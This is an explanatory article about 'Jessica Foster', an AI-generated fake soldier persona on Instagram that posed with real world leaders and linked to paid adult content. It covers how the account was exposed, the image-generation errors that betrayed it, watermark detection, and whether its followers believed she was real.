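# Jessica Foster, the AI-generated soldier with a million Instagram followers

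## The account and how it was exposed

"Jessica Foster" was a fictitious US Army soldier who appeared in pictures and videos made with artificial intelligence. Her Instagram account, @jessicaa.foster, was active from late November 2025 to March 2026 and drew about a million followers. Many of the pictures showed Foster, a blonde woman in uniform, beside President Donald Trump and other world leaders. The profile linked to pages where followers could pay for photographs, mostly of feet. Journalists in Spain and the United States exposed the account in March 2026, and Instagram removed it on 19 March. Nobody has publicly identified who was behind it.

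Foster was a synthetic persona, an invented person whose pictures, videos or words someone makes with AI and presents through a social media account. The person or group running such an account is its operator. Operators usually use an image generator, an AI system that makes or edits pictures from written instructions or reference pictures. Experts who spoke to the Washington Post thought an image generator had probably produced Foster. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Thousands have swooned over this MAGA dream girl. She’s made with AI* carried the Post's report, the fullest description of the account. (MAGA, short for "Make America Great Again", is Trump's slogan and the name of the movement that supports him.) Foster's profile had no AI label, a notice that AI made or altered the content. It linked to subscription platforms such as OnlyFans and Fanvue, where followers pay or tip for content,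 much of it pornographic.

Invented influencers existed before image generators. Lil Miquela, a computer-animated character launched in 2016 and commonly described as a robot, took up to two years to pass a million followers. There had also been invented soldiers before Foster. In June 2025 the National Guard's *Guard Identifies AI-Generated Fake Videos* (2025) warned the public about "Bob", an AI-generated man in uniform whose videos were circulating online. Foster's operator added famous people and regular references to current events.

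### The soldier on the profile

The Daily Beast reported that the profile text read "america first", followed by helmet and flag emoji, and then "yes i have one", with a finger emoji pointing down at the OnlyFans link. The operator sorted some of the material into galleries with names such as "training" and "dailyarmy".

The first post was a video of Foster in a tight shirt, sitting beneath an American flag. In the caption, the operator asked any straight man who liked an "American army girl" to stop scrolling and leave a heart, and the comments filled with red hearts. The request was useful because platforms use engagement, which includes comments, likes, shares and follows, to decide which posts to show to more people.

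By mid-March the account had posted more than 50 photos and videos, roughly one every two days. Some showed an imaginary barracks life: Foster in an army bunk, in desert camouflage, in front of an F-22 fighter jet, shoeless at an office desk, in a pillow fight with other female soldiers. The captions were often bawdy. In an early one, the operator had Foster claim that her "body count" had gone from zero to 28 since she joined the military.

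Other posts placed Foster in current events. According to The Daily Beast, she had "met" Trump at least six times in 2026 by 12 March. One picture showed her holding Nicolás Maduro, the Venezuelan president whom US forces captured in January. Another showed her taking part in an invasion of Greenland, the Danish territory that Trump wants the United States to acquire. The account's second-most-liked post showed her giving a speech at a conference of the Board of Peace, the international body that Trump created to mediate the conflict in Gaza. The operator mistakenly called it the "Border of Peace". In other pictures, Trump handed her red roses in the Oval Office on Valentine's Day, and she took a selfie with Melania Trump later in February. She also appeared in selfies with Vladimir Putin and Volodymyr Zelensky. The caption on the Zelensky selfie was "Mr. Zelenskyy, please wear a suit next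 time", a jibe at the Ukrainian president's habit of wearing military-style clothes to official meetings.

The account sometimes timed its posts closely to the news. On 28 February 2026, the day the United States began its strikes on Iran, it posted a picture of Foster walking across an airport tarmac with Trump. Sam Gregory, who directs Witness, a video-advocacy group that researches deepfakes, told the Post that the internet has many beautiful women, real and unreal, but that one "so proximate to power" and so close to the day's events has a different cachet. He thinks operators use current events to make a character stand out in a crowded feed, then send the people they attract to a paid site.

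### An invented woman among real people

Foster's pictures combined a synthetic persona with deepfakes of real people. People often call any picture like these a deepfake, but the word usually means a picture, video or recording, made or altered with AI, in which a real person appears to do or say something that never happened. The victim of a deepfake can deny it or complain. Nobody could do so on Foster's behalf because she did not exist, but her pictures also showed Trump, Putin and Messi, real people who never met her.

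Her supposed visit to the White House with the footballer Lionel Messi shows how the combination worked. Atlas News' *V005-EEUU TRUMP RECIBE A MESSI EN CASA BLANCA* (2026), a Reuters video with its script, records Trump welcoming Messi and the Inter Miami team on 5 March 2026 to mark their 2025 league title, then inviting the players to see the Oval Office. The account soon had images of Foster at the reception with both men. Only her presence was false, so a quick search on Messi and Trump would have confirmed the guests, place and timing without revealing the fabrication.

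Other operators were using the same method before Foster became known. 404 Media's *Instagram AI Influencers Are Defaming Celebrities With Sex Scandals* described faked bedroom pictures of invented women with real men, including Maduro and the basketball player LeBron James. Indicator, a publication about digital deception, found half a dozen synthetic influencers who posed with celebrities. Together they had roughly a million Instagram followers, and all but one had a page on Fanvue. A three-picture slideshow of one of these women with the wrestler and actor John Cena drew over 3.2 million likes. Foster's operator added a military uniform and political content to this method.

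### From Spanish sports pages to the Washington Post

Some Instagram users had called Foster a fake in the comments. Military veterans and members of Free Republic, a conservative forum, had noticed mistakes in the pictures, above all a uniform name tape with her first name where the Army puts the surname. These doubts did little to slow the account's growth.

The press discovered Foster through football. *Post-truth and beyond* (Diaz, 2026), the text of an article that Fast Company published on 11 March, recounts how Diaz found her in the Spanish sports media, which had taken up the faked Inter Miami pictures. Coverage spread through sports outlets in Spain and Latin America, then to television and national papers such as 20 Minutos. No major American news outlet had yet mentioned the account, even though it had a million followers and was about American politics. The operator had used pictures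 of Messi to reach a larger audience, but they also attracted football reporters, who had no particular reason to find an American soldier appealing.

Fast Company's article described the whole scheme for American readers: the anonymous operator, the forged meetings and the link to OnlyFans. The Daily Beast followed on 12 March, crediting Fast Company and the Spanish sports paper Marca. Several later reports summarized these two articles. Raw Story's *MAGA fans duped into signing up for OnlyFans by AI model* repeated the Daily Beast's account, and Net Influencer's *AI Influencer Jessica Foster Draws Nearly 1M Instagram Followers* relied largely on Fast Company's.

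In a separate investigation, Silverman and Mantzarlis (2026) reported in *Briefing*, Indicator's newsletter of 13 March, on ten more accounts that used fake celebrity pictures to sell adult content. The accounts had nearly three million followers in all, about a third of them Foster's. Silverman also subscribed to her OnlyFans page and got an answer about it from OnlyFans, which had not replied to Fast Company's request for comment before that outlet published its article.

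The Washington Post then contacted the institutions shown in the pictures. An Army spokeswoman said officials could find no record of Jessica Foster. The missing record alone would not rule out a real soldier posting under a false name. It is stronger evidence when combined with the visible errors in the pictures and Gregory's other observations, that the images had no traceable origin and that Foster had no history outside the account. The White House and Meta, which owns Instagram, did not respond to the Post.

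The account's operator did not reply to the Post's request for comment, but afterwards, on Wednesday 18 March, posted a new picture of Foster aboard a military vessel in the Strait of Hormuz, the shipping lane at the centre of the Iran war. Instagram took the account down the next day, according to La Sicilia's *The rise and fall of the patriotic "soldieress" star* (2026). The Inquirer carried the Post's report on 20 March.

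### Conflicting dates and numbers

Reporters disagree about when the account began. The Post dated the first video to Thanksgiving, which fell on 27 November in 2025, while Diaz wrote that the profile went live on 14 December. The November date is better supported. The Daily Beast credited Diaz's article but still put the first posts in November, and its description of the opening post matches the Post's, including the flag and the caption's shaky grammar. Diaz gave no basis for the December date. Net Influencer repeats it but cites Fast Company, so the date has only one source. Both dates could be right if the operator renamed an older account in mid-December, though no reporter has suggested this.

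The reported follower counts differ only slightly. Net Influencer gave "nearly 1 million". Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026), published in November, more than seven months after the account had gone, gave "close to one million" and linked to a Euronews article of 17 March. Silverman and Mantzarlis reported a million on 13 March, and the Post's report in The Philadelphia Inquirer a week later gave "more than a million". The Post's figure is the best one for the account's final days because its reporters were watching the profile while it was still up. Gaining a million followers between Thanksgiving and Fast Company's article works out at between nine and ten thousand a day.

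The number of likes is less certain. The Daily Beast reported hundreds of thousands on each photo, and La Sicilia used nearly the same phrase. NDTV's *MAGA Fell In Love With A Blonde US Army Soldier* reported tens of thousands, adding that some photos had passed 30,000. The lower range is more believable as a typical figure, because NDTV gave a specific number and would have had little reason to mention 30,000 likes if every picture drew ten times as many. A few posts may have done far better, as the slideshow with John Cena did for another persona, but none of these outlets published a post-by-post count. The number of comments is better established, since the Post counted more than 100,000 in total, or about 2,000 per post.

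### The missing operator

An OnlyFans spokesperson told Silverman and Mantzarlis that the linked account belonged to a creator whose identity the company had verified, and the photographs there appeared to show a real woman who kept her face hidden. The company did not say who she was. She might be the operator, a partner or someone the operator paid for pictures, so naming her would not necessarily identify the operator. On the Reddit forum r/Military, an Air Force veteran guessed that the account was a psychological operation but offered no evidence.

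On 24 April the news site Military.com published *AI MAGA Influencer, Service Member Scams Fuel ‘Digital Stolen Valor’ Rise* (2026), which opens with Foster's case but does not name anyone behind the account. A Pentagon official told the site that impersonating a member of the armed forces breaks federal law and referred its questions to the FBI, which had not replied by publication. As of early December 2026, nobody has publicly identified the operator, and there is no known arrest or confession.

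Copycat accounts appeared soon after the removal, NDTV reported. On 1 November 2026 an X account named "Anna Blackwell" posted a picture of a woman in Army uniform standing with Trump, and Lead Stories found that some of the account's other images had come from Foster's Instagram page. X's information page listed the Blackwell account as created in July 2026, renamed seven times and based in Nigeria. These details do not show where Foster came from, since anyone who saved the pictures before 19 March could have reposted them.

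## How the images were made and what gave them away

No source names the image generator behind Foster. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, lists only "synthetic image generation technology" in its entry on her, *Incident 1422* (2026). The operator has never described how the images were made, so the best clues come from research papers on similar tools and from the mistakes viewers found in the pictures.

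### Keeping one face across many scenes

An image generator given only a written description, such as "a blonde soldier with blue eyes", will usually produce a different person each time because many faces fit the same words. An account like Foster's therefore depends on character consistency, or keeping the same invented face and body recognizable across many pictures. Sam Gregory of Witness told the Post that advances in AI have made this easier. They have also made it easier to put the character next to real public figures, so that she seems to be at the centre of actual events.

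In the simplest method, the user supplies a reference picture of the person with each written instruction, and the model works out the face again each time. *Persistent Identity Preservation in Generative Image Models* (Ren, Zhang and Xia, 2026) describes this as the main method for commercial models, because users cannot retrain them.

Fine-tuning stores the face in the model instead. Someone collects pictures of one person and trains an existing model on them until it can produce that person in new settings. This takes more preparation and generally requires a model that its developer has released for others to modify. Ren and colleagues also tested a stored profile of the face that works with several different generators. They found that the profile preserved likeness best, but their company, Phota Labs, sells it.

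A user can also start from a finished picture and ask an editing model to change everything except the person. *Z-Image* (2025), a paper from the month Foster's account probably began, shows its model taking a figure in winter clothes from one picture and blending it into a lakeside scene from another.

A face can drift with any of these methods. Ren and colleagues measured the drift on about 300 subjects with a face-recognition model, which turns each face into a list of numbers. They averaged the lists from several photographs of each person, then compared each generated face's list with that average. Likeness declined most when users made one edit after another, when the face was small and when the picture included several people.

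Clothes are harder to keep consistent across images than faces. According to *CharaConsist* (2025), methods that copy a reference face cannot guarantee the same clothing or setting. *Beyond Facial Consistency* (2026) reports that most later methods still do not preserve face, character and overall appearance together. This could explain why Foster remained recognizable while the insignia on her uniforms made no sense.

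Errors are also harder to spot in an invented face than in a real one. Ren and colleagues asked only the subjects themselves, or people who knew them, to judge likeness, because strangers miss small differences. Since Foster did not exist, her followers could compare a new picture only with her earlier ones, and they could mistake a slightly different nose for a change of angle.

### Adding a real public figure

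Millions of people know Trump's face, so a poor likeness would be obvious, but there are many photographs of him to use as references. An operator can give a model pictures of two people and ask for a scene containing both. One example in *Z-Image* puts two separate people on a campus in matching graduation clothes. *CanvasComposer* (2025) describes a system in which the user arranges pictures of several people on a canvas and the model turns the arrangement into a group photograph. A model trained only to reproduce its input tends to copy each figure unchanged, including the pose. *CanvasComposer* reduces this problem by training on different photographs of the same people.

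Image generators still had difficulty with groups when Foster's account was active. According to *Ar2Can* (2025), the editing model FLUX.1 Kontext was excellent at preserving one face but often merged or swapped faces when there were several, which the paper attributes to training mainly on pictures of single subjects. *AnyPhoto* (2026) lists missing, extra and misplaced people among the failures in group images, and reports that such failures usually get worse as the group grows. Many of Foster's best-known pictures show her with only one or two famous people, which is easier to generate. The operator could also discard failures, since posting every other day required only one good image each time.

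The account's videos may have begun as still pictures. Schenk (2026), in *Warning*, used Google's Gemini chatbot to turn a still image of a robot into a short clip, and the same technique works for a human character. Nobody has established whether Foster's operator used it.

It is also unclear whether the operator generated whole scenes or inserted Foster into real press photographs. If the operator altered real photographs, a reverse image search (which starts from a picture instead of words) might find the originals, but the main reports on Foster mention none.

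### The mistakes in the pictures

"Visible glitches" helped convince Gregory that Foster was "obviously AI." They include rendering faults, where the generator drew something badly, and factual errors in details it drew well.

The Daily Beast noticed incorrect American flags in the pictures, including the one behind Foster in her first post, but did not say what was wrong with them. These are rendering faults. An image generator can produce something that looks like the flag at a glance without getting the 50 stars and 13 stripes right.

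Lead Stories found a similar fault in the picture that the "Anna Blackwell" account posted in November, apparently one of Foster's. Two armed men in Trump's entourage look almost identical. They wear bulletproof vests but no visible earpieces, while Trump, whom they are supposedly protecting, has no vest. The woman's uniform skirt is well above the knee and she wears high black heels, whereas the Army's guide prescribes a knee-length skirt and low brown pumps. Image generators can easily produce a longer skirt, so the operator may have preferred a short one.

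The best-known mistake is the name tape reading "JESSICA" in the picture of Foster holding Maduro. Diaz called it the smoking gun in *The most popular MAGA influencer you've never heard of* (2026), the original Fast Company article. The lettering was legible, but a real name tape shows a soldier's last name. The earlier fake soldier "Bob" also had a first name on his tape, the National Guard noted, but his uniform had gibberish in place of "U.S. Army" too. In both cases, the person making the pictures may have asked for a soldier with a certain first name and failed to notice where the generator put it.

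Foster's insignia were also contradictory. The Post's reporters found that they variously identified her as a staff sergeant, a Ranger School graduate and a one-star general. A staff sergeant can be a Ranger School graduate but cannot also be a general, because staff sergeants are enlisted soldiers and generals are officers.

The "Border of Peace" mistake may have been the operator's rather than the image generator's, perhaps because the operator misheard or mistranslated "Board of Peace". The Daily Beast presents the phrase as Foster's description of the event, which suggests that it came from the caption. The Post's wording leaves open whether it also appeared on a sign in the picture. If it did, the generator spelled the words correctly and probably took them from the operator's instructions.

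According to The Daily Beast, the background of the Super Bowl picture showed the Kansas City Chiefs as one of the teams, although they had not reached the playoffs that season. The Chiefs had played in the previous three Super Bowls, so a generator trained on older pictures could easily have added them if the operator asked for a Super Bowl without naming the teams.

### Which clues will last

Rendering faults should become rarer as generators improve. Tal Hagin, an analyst who tracks false war footage, told PolitiFact in March 2026 that fakes were becoming harder even for experienced experts to identify, and the site noted that extra fingers were no longer the giveaway they had been. Some fakes still have such faults, because not every operator uses the best tool or checks the result. PolitiFact was still finding gibberish on uniforms in wartime videos in April, and in September Nover and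 Waldvogel (2026) reported in *REVEALED* on viral pictures of Trump kissing an aide in which the woman's hand had six fingers. An extra finger is therefore still good evidence of a fake, though its absence is only weak evidence that a photograph is real.

Factual errors in the images depend on the operator as much as on the generator. The Army publishes its uniform guide, and an operator who read it could have corrected the skirt and shoes. A generator with better information about the Army might put a surname on the name tape without being asked, and it might look up which teams played in the Super Bowl, but the scenes would still be false.

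Foster's missing history is the hardest flaw for an operator to fix. PolitiFact advises readers to check whether there is only one picture or angle of an event that many people would have witnessed. If Foster had really addressed a Board of Peace conference, other people would have photographed her there. An operator can invent a hometown and a school, and even create accounts for imaginary friends, but cannot easily add her to independent photographers' pictures or the Army's records.

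This check works best on a persona who claims a public life. The operator made Foster much easier to expose as fake by showing her beside presidents. The check would be less useful for a fictional soldier who posted only from her bunk, because she would need no witnesses and a real private person may also leave little trace online.

### What a watermark test could have shown

Provenance data records where a file came from. It can take the form of content credentials, which are attached to the file and can be lost when someone takes a screenshot, or a watermark, which is part of the picture itself. Google's SynthID, for example, adds a pattern that people cannot see but a detector can. According to The Next Web's *Google’s SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake*, this watermark survives screenshots, resizing and compression.

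The public could check for SynthID throughout the life of Foster's account. Google added a checker to Gemini in late 2025, and Indicator mentioned a researcher's trial of the technology on 21 November, six days before Foster probably first posted. EBU Spotlight's *Dispatch* recounts that in January 2026, fact-checkers used SynthID to expose fake pictures of Maduro's capture hours before the White House released a real photograph.

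The same month, Lead Stories tested a picture that supposedly showed "Elsa Thora", another blonde persona, aboard a ship during a military operation. Gemini detected a SynthID watermark in it. Hive's detector, which does not rely on the watermark, rated the picture as likely AI-generated with only 66.3 percent confidence.

The main March reports on Foster, in Fast Company, The Daily Beast, Indicator and the Post, do not describe a test like this on her pictures. The Post ran one on the kissing pictures six months later, using tools from OpenAI and Google. A positive result on one of Foster's pictures would have been strong evidence that a Google tool had made or edited it, and would have confirmed what the Post's experts thought was only probable. It would not have identified the operator or settled any questions about the faceless photographs on OnlyFans.

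Finding no SynthID watermark in Foster's pictures would have meant very little. OpenAI adopted SynthID only in May 2026, two months after Instagram removed Foster. Even the public website that Google opened in October covers only pictures made with tools from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and the Korean company Kakao. For *Google Launches New Website to Detect AI Fakes*, Novak (2026) uploaded a picture made with Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, and the site found no watermark.

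The tools used to check for AI images have also made mistakes. When reporters from The Intercept (2026) tested a White House picture in January 2026, Gemini first identified Google's watermark in it, then labeled it an authentic photograph. Schenk discovered in July that Gemini was repeating its result for the first file in a chat when users asked about later files, a bug that Google soon fixed. In October, Google updated its detector after Full Fact (2026) found that it had flagged five politicians' images as AI-made or edited, although the people who posted them said they were not. Anyone testing Foster's pictures in March would have been wise to check each one more than once, using a new chat each time.

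Detection tools that don't look for a known watermark are even less reliable. When the kissing pictures circulated again in December, Novak ran them through ZeroGPT, a popular detector, which rated one "93% real" (*That's Not Natalie Harp With President Trump. But Is It AI?*, 2026). Google's site then found OpenAI's watermark.

Poor copies cause further errors. Silverman and Mantzarlis describe an X account that ran forensic software on a screenshot of an Instagram post, then accused the New York Times of fabricating a genuine photograph of a crowd in Tehran. Foster's original posts are gone, so anyone who analyses her pictures now must rely on saved copies. Most forensic software works poorly on those copies, but a watermark, if there ever was one, might still be detectable.

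### When operators stole their pictures

Before image generators were good enough, people who created fake women for political accounts usually copied a real woman's photographs. In 2023 a Twitter account in the name of Erica Marsh, supposedly a former Biden campaign worker, became famous for "rage bait", posts designed to make people angry enough to respond. One drew more than 27 million views. In *How a real Trump supporter unknowingly became the face of a fake*, Rosales and Timm-Garcia traced the photographs to Courtney Ballesteros, a 26-year-old Trump voter in Florida. Friends had told Ballesteros about the account, and she recognized pictures she had taken nearly a decade earlier outside her church and in her grandmother's yard.

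The Marsh case shows that visual clues can mislead. An expert told the Washington Post that the photographs showed possible signs of digital manipulation, according to The Hill's *Twitter suspends viral 'Erica Marsh' account*. Hany Farid, a digital forensics specialist at the University of California, Berkeley, later examined them for CNN and found no evidence of manipulation, and Ballesteros's account supports Farid. Neither the Biden campaign nor the Obama Foundation had any record of Marsh, which correctly showed that the identity was false but could not show whether the pictures were fake.

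A larger case followed before the 2024 election. *'My identity is stolen'*, by Polglase, Munsi and colleagues, identified 56 pro-Trump accounts on X that used pictures of attractive young women, working with the Centre for Information Resilience, a non-profit investigative group. Some of the pictures appeared to be AI-generated, but many belonged to 17 real European influencers, whom the investigators found partly by reverse image search. "Luna", a supposed Trump supporter from Wisconsin with nearly 30,000 followers, had the face of Debbie Nederlof, a German optician and part-time model. The operators had often edited Trump slogans onto the women's plain clothes.

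Complaining rarely helped the victims. Nederlof said that platforms usually told her there was too little proof that the profiles were fake. She had succeeded only once, when a photographer threatened to sue over copyright. X removed most of the 56 accounts in the day before CNN published its findings. The investigators could interview real women and show the original photographs, which made the deception easy to prove.

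No woman could recognize her own face in Foster's and contact a reporter, and no photographer owned the original. Before the press coverage, a reverse image search would probably have led only to Foster's own posts or copies of them. When Lead Stories searched for the Blackwell picture in November, Google returned articles about Foster, but only because journalists had already exposed her.

Generating the images also meant that the operator didn't need existing photos. Whoever ran the Luna account could post Nederlof on a beach or add a slogan to her shirt, but only by using pictures she had already published. Emily Horne, a former Twitter policy official, told CNN in 2024 that altering individual images at that level was difficult to automate and sustain. Less than two years later, Foster's operator could show her on a tarmac with Trump on the day the strikes on Iran began.

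An AI-generated persona can still harm a real person. 404 Media found that guides to making AI influencers repeatedly recommended putting an invented face onto stolen video of a real woman, so that the movement and body would look real. The woman may never find out, because her face no longer appears. There are no reports that Foster's videos were made this way, but it hasn't been ruled out.

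## Whether the followers believed she was real

Several reports on Foster treated her followers as victims. Diaz's Fast Company article said in its subheading that a fake soldier had "duped a million patriots". The Daily Beast's *MAGA Men Humiliated After Being Duped by AI Foot Fetish Model* gave a smaller number, reporting that she had apparently "swindled scores of MAGA men". NDTV quoted Adam Kinzinger, a former Republican congressman, who had read the comments under her pictures and concluded that "the MAGAs, the old men" were falling for AI.

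The claim that Foster fooled a million Trump supporters assumes that every follower was a person rather than an automated account, supported Trump, and thought Foster existed. For the deception to have consequences, that belief would also have to change what followers did, such as paying, sharing a post or voting. There is some evidence for each assumption, but none of it covers close to a million people.

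### Who followed her

The main reports on Foster do not include an audit of her followers for bots, or automated accounts. Instagram users can buy fake followers in bulk, and those with new accounts have an obvious reason to, though nothing suggests that Foster's operator did. The comments are better evidence of a human audience than the follower count. Many came from accounts with men in their profile photos, according to the Post's report in The Philadelphia Inquirer, although the photos may not show the accounts' real owners. A Brazilian transportation official with a verified account liked most of Foster's pictures and called her "linda", Portuguese for beautiful.

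The Brazilian's interest also shows that the audience was not all American. Foster's pictures with the footballers Lionel Messi and Cristiano Ronaldo, and the early coverage in Spain and Latin America, probably attracted followers from abroad, though it is unclear how many. The account had a million followers six days after Messi's White House visit, so most had probably followed her before the visit, but nobody has published a day-by-day count. Some who found her through the coverage may have read that she was AI before they followed her.

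Meta could say where the followers lived and how old they were, but their politics would still be uncertain. Trump supporters were probably overrepresented, since pictures that flatter him are likely to attract more of his supporters than his opponents. However, the caption on the first post appealed to straight men who liked an army girl, and some of those men might have had no opinion about Trump.

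### What the comments can show

The account's roughly 100,000 comments amount to about one for every ten followers. Some people surely commented more than once, so well over 900,000 followers may never have written anything. Those who commented were probably keener than the rest. Instagram also lets account holders delete comments, so the operator could have removed accusations that Foster was fake.

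The Post reported that some commenters called her AI, while many others praised her looks, sent heart-eyes emojis or cheered her on. No outlet has published a count of each kind, and even a count would be hard to interpret, because people can admire a picture without believing its subject is real. The hearts under the first video are especially weak evidence of belief, since the caption asked for them.

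One user asked Foster, "Why do you NEVER reply?", apparently thinking that she could answer. Many similar questions would be good evidence that people believed she was real, but the Post quoted only this one.

Justine Moore, an investor at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, wrote on X that she was "genuinely floored by how many dudes are following influencers that are clearly AI". A man can follow such an account whether or not he has noticed that the woman is AI, so her remark is not evidence that the followers believed the women were real.

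There is even less evidence that belief in Foster changed what people did. Diaz reported that tips on her OnlyFans page could exceed $100 on a single post, but subscribers could have paid for the faceless photographs that Silverman and Mantzarlis found there without believing that the woman was a soldier or had met Trump. There are no reports of anyone changing a vote or a political opinion because of Foster.

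The claim also appears in the AI incident monitor of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries. The monitor's entry, *AI-Generated Persona 'Jessica Foster' Deceives MAGA Supporters Online* (2026), describes political propaganda that "misled over a million followers" and influenced public perception. According to a note on the page, an AI system wrote this explanation, and the OECD warns readers not to report the monitor's contents as its official view.

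The entry cites no survey or audience data. The only figure of a million in the coverage was the follower count, so the AI system seems to have treated every follower as someone Foster had misled. But that count would also include any journalist investigating the account, veteran collecting mistakes in her uniform, or man who enjoyed the pictures as fantasy.

### How well people recognize AI pictures

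Without a survey of Foster's followers, the nearest substitute is research on how often people in general mistake AI pictures for real ones. The results depend heavily on the pictures. *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (Kim and Kim, 2026) tested 1,664 people online between August 2025 and January 2026, a period that overlaps with the first months of Foster's account. Each person judged 20 portraits from a pool of 210. A third of the pool were real photographs, and the rest came from ChatGPT-4o or Google's Imagen 3. Participants were right 85.2 percent of the time on average.

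*We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025) reported a much lower average score of 54 percent among 165 users, barely better than guessing. Pavão deliberately chose difficult cases, so the result shows how badly people do with the most convincing images, and Kim and Kim's result is probably closer to how they do with ordinary portraits.

Kinzinger's remark about old men is partly consistent with Kim and Kim's findings. Among people using phones, accuracy fell by about 0.6 percentage points with each year of age, or 18 points between a 30-year-old and a 60-year-old. But older women on phones were less accurate than older men, by about 16 points among people in their sixties.

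Videos seem harder to judge. *Sure Enough to Share?* (Xue, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reports a November 2025 study in which 973 American adults watched 18 silent clips of everyday scenes, half of them real and half made with Sora 2, Veo 3 or Midjourney. Participants identified 62.5 percent correctly, and Republicans scored somewhat lower than Democrats. The least accurate quarter were right 45 percent of the time, but their confidence averaged 62 percent.

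This experiment also offers some evidence on whether belief affects behavior. Xue and colleagues asked participants how likely they were to share each clip with family or friends. Participants with unwarranted certainty in their judgments tended to be more willing to share clips they took for real and less willing to share clips they took for AI. This is a correlation, and it concerns what participants said they would share, not what they did share, but it suggests that mistaking an AI video for a real one can help it spread.

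Unlike the people in these experiments, Foster's followers had not been told to look for AI, which probably made them less suspicious. But they could see dozens of pictures of the same woman, including her selfies with Putin and Zelensky, and could read comments from people who had noticed the mistakes.

The general public's ability to recognize AI-generated images also doesn't establish how many of Foster's followers believed she was real, because believers may have been more likely to follow her. Suppose that ten million people saw her posts and 15 percent of them thought she was real. If only believers followed her, those 1.5 million people could account for her entire following. If believers and doubters were equally likely to follow her, only 15 percent of her followers would have believed she was real.

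### A Japanese figure that measures something else

One percentage that might seem to show whether Foster's followers believed she was real comes from a passage about Japan. The Decoder's *AI-generated influencers flood social media with pro-Trump content ahead of midterms*, which includes Foster's account among its examples, mentions fake AI videos and messages around Japan's lower house election of 8 February 2026. It then reports that 51.5 percent of respondents in a survey by Professor Shinichi Yamaguchi of the International University of Japan "believed such fake news to be true". A reader would naturally take this to mean that half of the respondents had believed AI fakes from that election.

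Yamaguchi and his colleagues at GLOCOM, a research center at the university, carried out the survey from 1 to 5 February 2024, two years before the election. GLOCOM's *偽・誤情報、ファクトチェック、教育啓発に関する調査研究* (2024), a study of misinformation, fact-checking and public education, lists the 15 false claims they tested, none of which was about an AI persona. All had circulated in Japan in 2022 and 2023. One was that saunas kill 17,000 people a year, and another was that a court in the Philippines had issued an international warrant for Bill Gates's arrest.

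The figure also covers only respondents who had already seen at least one of the claims, which was 3,700 of the 5,000 people in the main survey. For each claim, the researchers asked those who had seen it whether it was true, then averaged the results, giving more weight to claims that more people had seen. On average, 51.5 percent thought the claim was correct, 14.5 percent thought it was wrong, and about a third chose neither.

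The mistake seems to have developed gradually. On 7 February 2026 the Japan Times used the figure in an article on AI fakes in the election. The summary of that article in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Japan* still attributes it to a 2024 study. The Decoder's *Japan's lower house election becomes a testing ground for generative AI misinformation*, which draws on the Japan Times, refers only to "a comprehensive survey". The article that mentions Foster then tied the figure to AI fakes from the election by using the word "such".

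Jiji Press' *False Info Perceived as True by Many Voters in Japan Election* describes a different survey that did cover the election, in which Morihiro Ogasawara of Toyo University questioned voters from election night until 10 February. Of 1,793 respondents, 921 had encountered false information from the campaign, and about 80 percent of those had taken it as true. This is better evidence about Japanese voters, but believing a false claim about a campaign is different from believing that an invented woman on Instagram is real.

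### Followers who may not have cared

Diaz argued in his article that many followers were indifferent to whether Foster was real. He wrote that her followers "didn't really care much" about the flaws in her pictures. In his view, people approve of anything that satisfies their existing beliefs and desires, even after they learn that it is false. He quoted the conservative commentator Ara Rubyan, who wrote that for Foster's audience "the 'human' part was entirely optional".

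Rubyan also wrote of "how badly a million people needed her to be real", which is a different idea. A follower who needs Foster to be real has a reason to ignore evidence that she is AI-generated and would be disappointed to learn the truth, whereas someone who treats her as a fantasy would not be disappointed.

Jessica Foster's follower count did not collapse in the days between Fast Company's article and the account's removal, which gives Diaz some support. If most followers had believed she was real and felt betrayed, many might have left. But they may not have seen the news, most of which was only days old, or may not have bothered to unfollow her. Curious newcomers could also have replaced those who left.

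Neither Diaz nor Rubyan had a survey of the followers to support their reading, and the claim that Foster fooled a million people has the same weakness. But their reading doesn't require a million people to have overlooked the name tape, the insignia and the unlikely friendships with world leaders.

### A test with an invented student

Olivia Moore, who also works at Andreessen Horowitz, ran an experiment in August 2026 that shows how an audience can react when it discovers that a persona is AI. During "Bama Rush", new students at the University of Alabama spend a week competing for places in sororities, which are women's social clubs, and thousands of people follow the contest on TikTok for entertainment. Moore entered "Janie", a shy redhead with glasses whom she had created with ChatGPT (Moore, 2026, *Your Favorite Creator Isn't Real*).

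Moore used two video generators to make Janie talk and dance. She spent half an hour a day and about $100 in total. She did not disclose that the videos were AI-generated, which broke TikTok's rules. In a week, Janie gained 1,300 followers and more than a million views.

The first video drew over 100 comments. By Moore's estimate, about 70 percent were compliments and 30 percent said that Janie was AI. By the second day, Reddit users had noticed that the number of drawers in her dresser changed between videos and that the lettering on her T-shirt was gibberish. Moore says in *A Fake Sorority Hopeful Took Over RushTok* (Burba, 2026) that viewers had reached a consensus by about the third day. Their opinion of Janie dropped sharply, then recovered as Moore added jokes for people who knew the secret. In one video, Janie described herself as a good listener who tries "not to hallucinate", a reference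 to chatbots making things up.

Some people said they hated anything made with AI and would block the account, but many kept watching and offered advice on the plot. When Moore revealed herself, the existing audience responded warmly. The comments became much more negative once the video reached people who had not followed the story.

Media coverage of Janie made the same error as the coverage of Foster. The summary Fox News attached to *An AI-generated influencer entered Alabama 'RushTok'* (Watson, 2026) claimed that thousands of fans "couldn't tell the difference". But by Moore's own account, some viewers could tell from the first video, and they soon convinced the rest.

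Janie's case shows that people will follow a persona they know to be artificial, as Diaz thought Foster's followers did, but it is a poor guide to how many of Foster's followers did so. Foster had about 800 times as many followers as Janie, whose audience was mostly adult women watching a competition. A man who follows a soldier because he finds her attractive may care much more about whether she exists. Moore also started dropping hints once viewers had caught on, whereas Foster's operator kept up the pretense to the end. Moore judged the audience's mood from comments, which have the same limits as evidence as in Foster's case.

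Moore also has a professional interest in the outcome. She told Burba that she invests in many products people use to make things with AI. Her firm has backed Doublespeed, a startup that sells AI-run social media accounts, according to *a16z-Backed Startup Sells Thousands of ‘Synthetic Influencers’ to Manipulate Social Media* (2025). A finding that audiences happily accept invented people would suit her. But she did report the hostile reactions, and concluded that people feel tricked when creators hide their use of AI.

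### Whether an AI label would have mattered

Foster's followers never had to decide whether to keep following her after seeing an AI label. TikTok labeled eight of Janie's 20 videos as AI-generated, and Moore saw no effect on views or comments. But regular viewers already knew Janie was AI-generated by the time most of the videos appeared.

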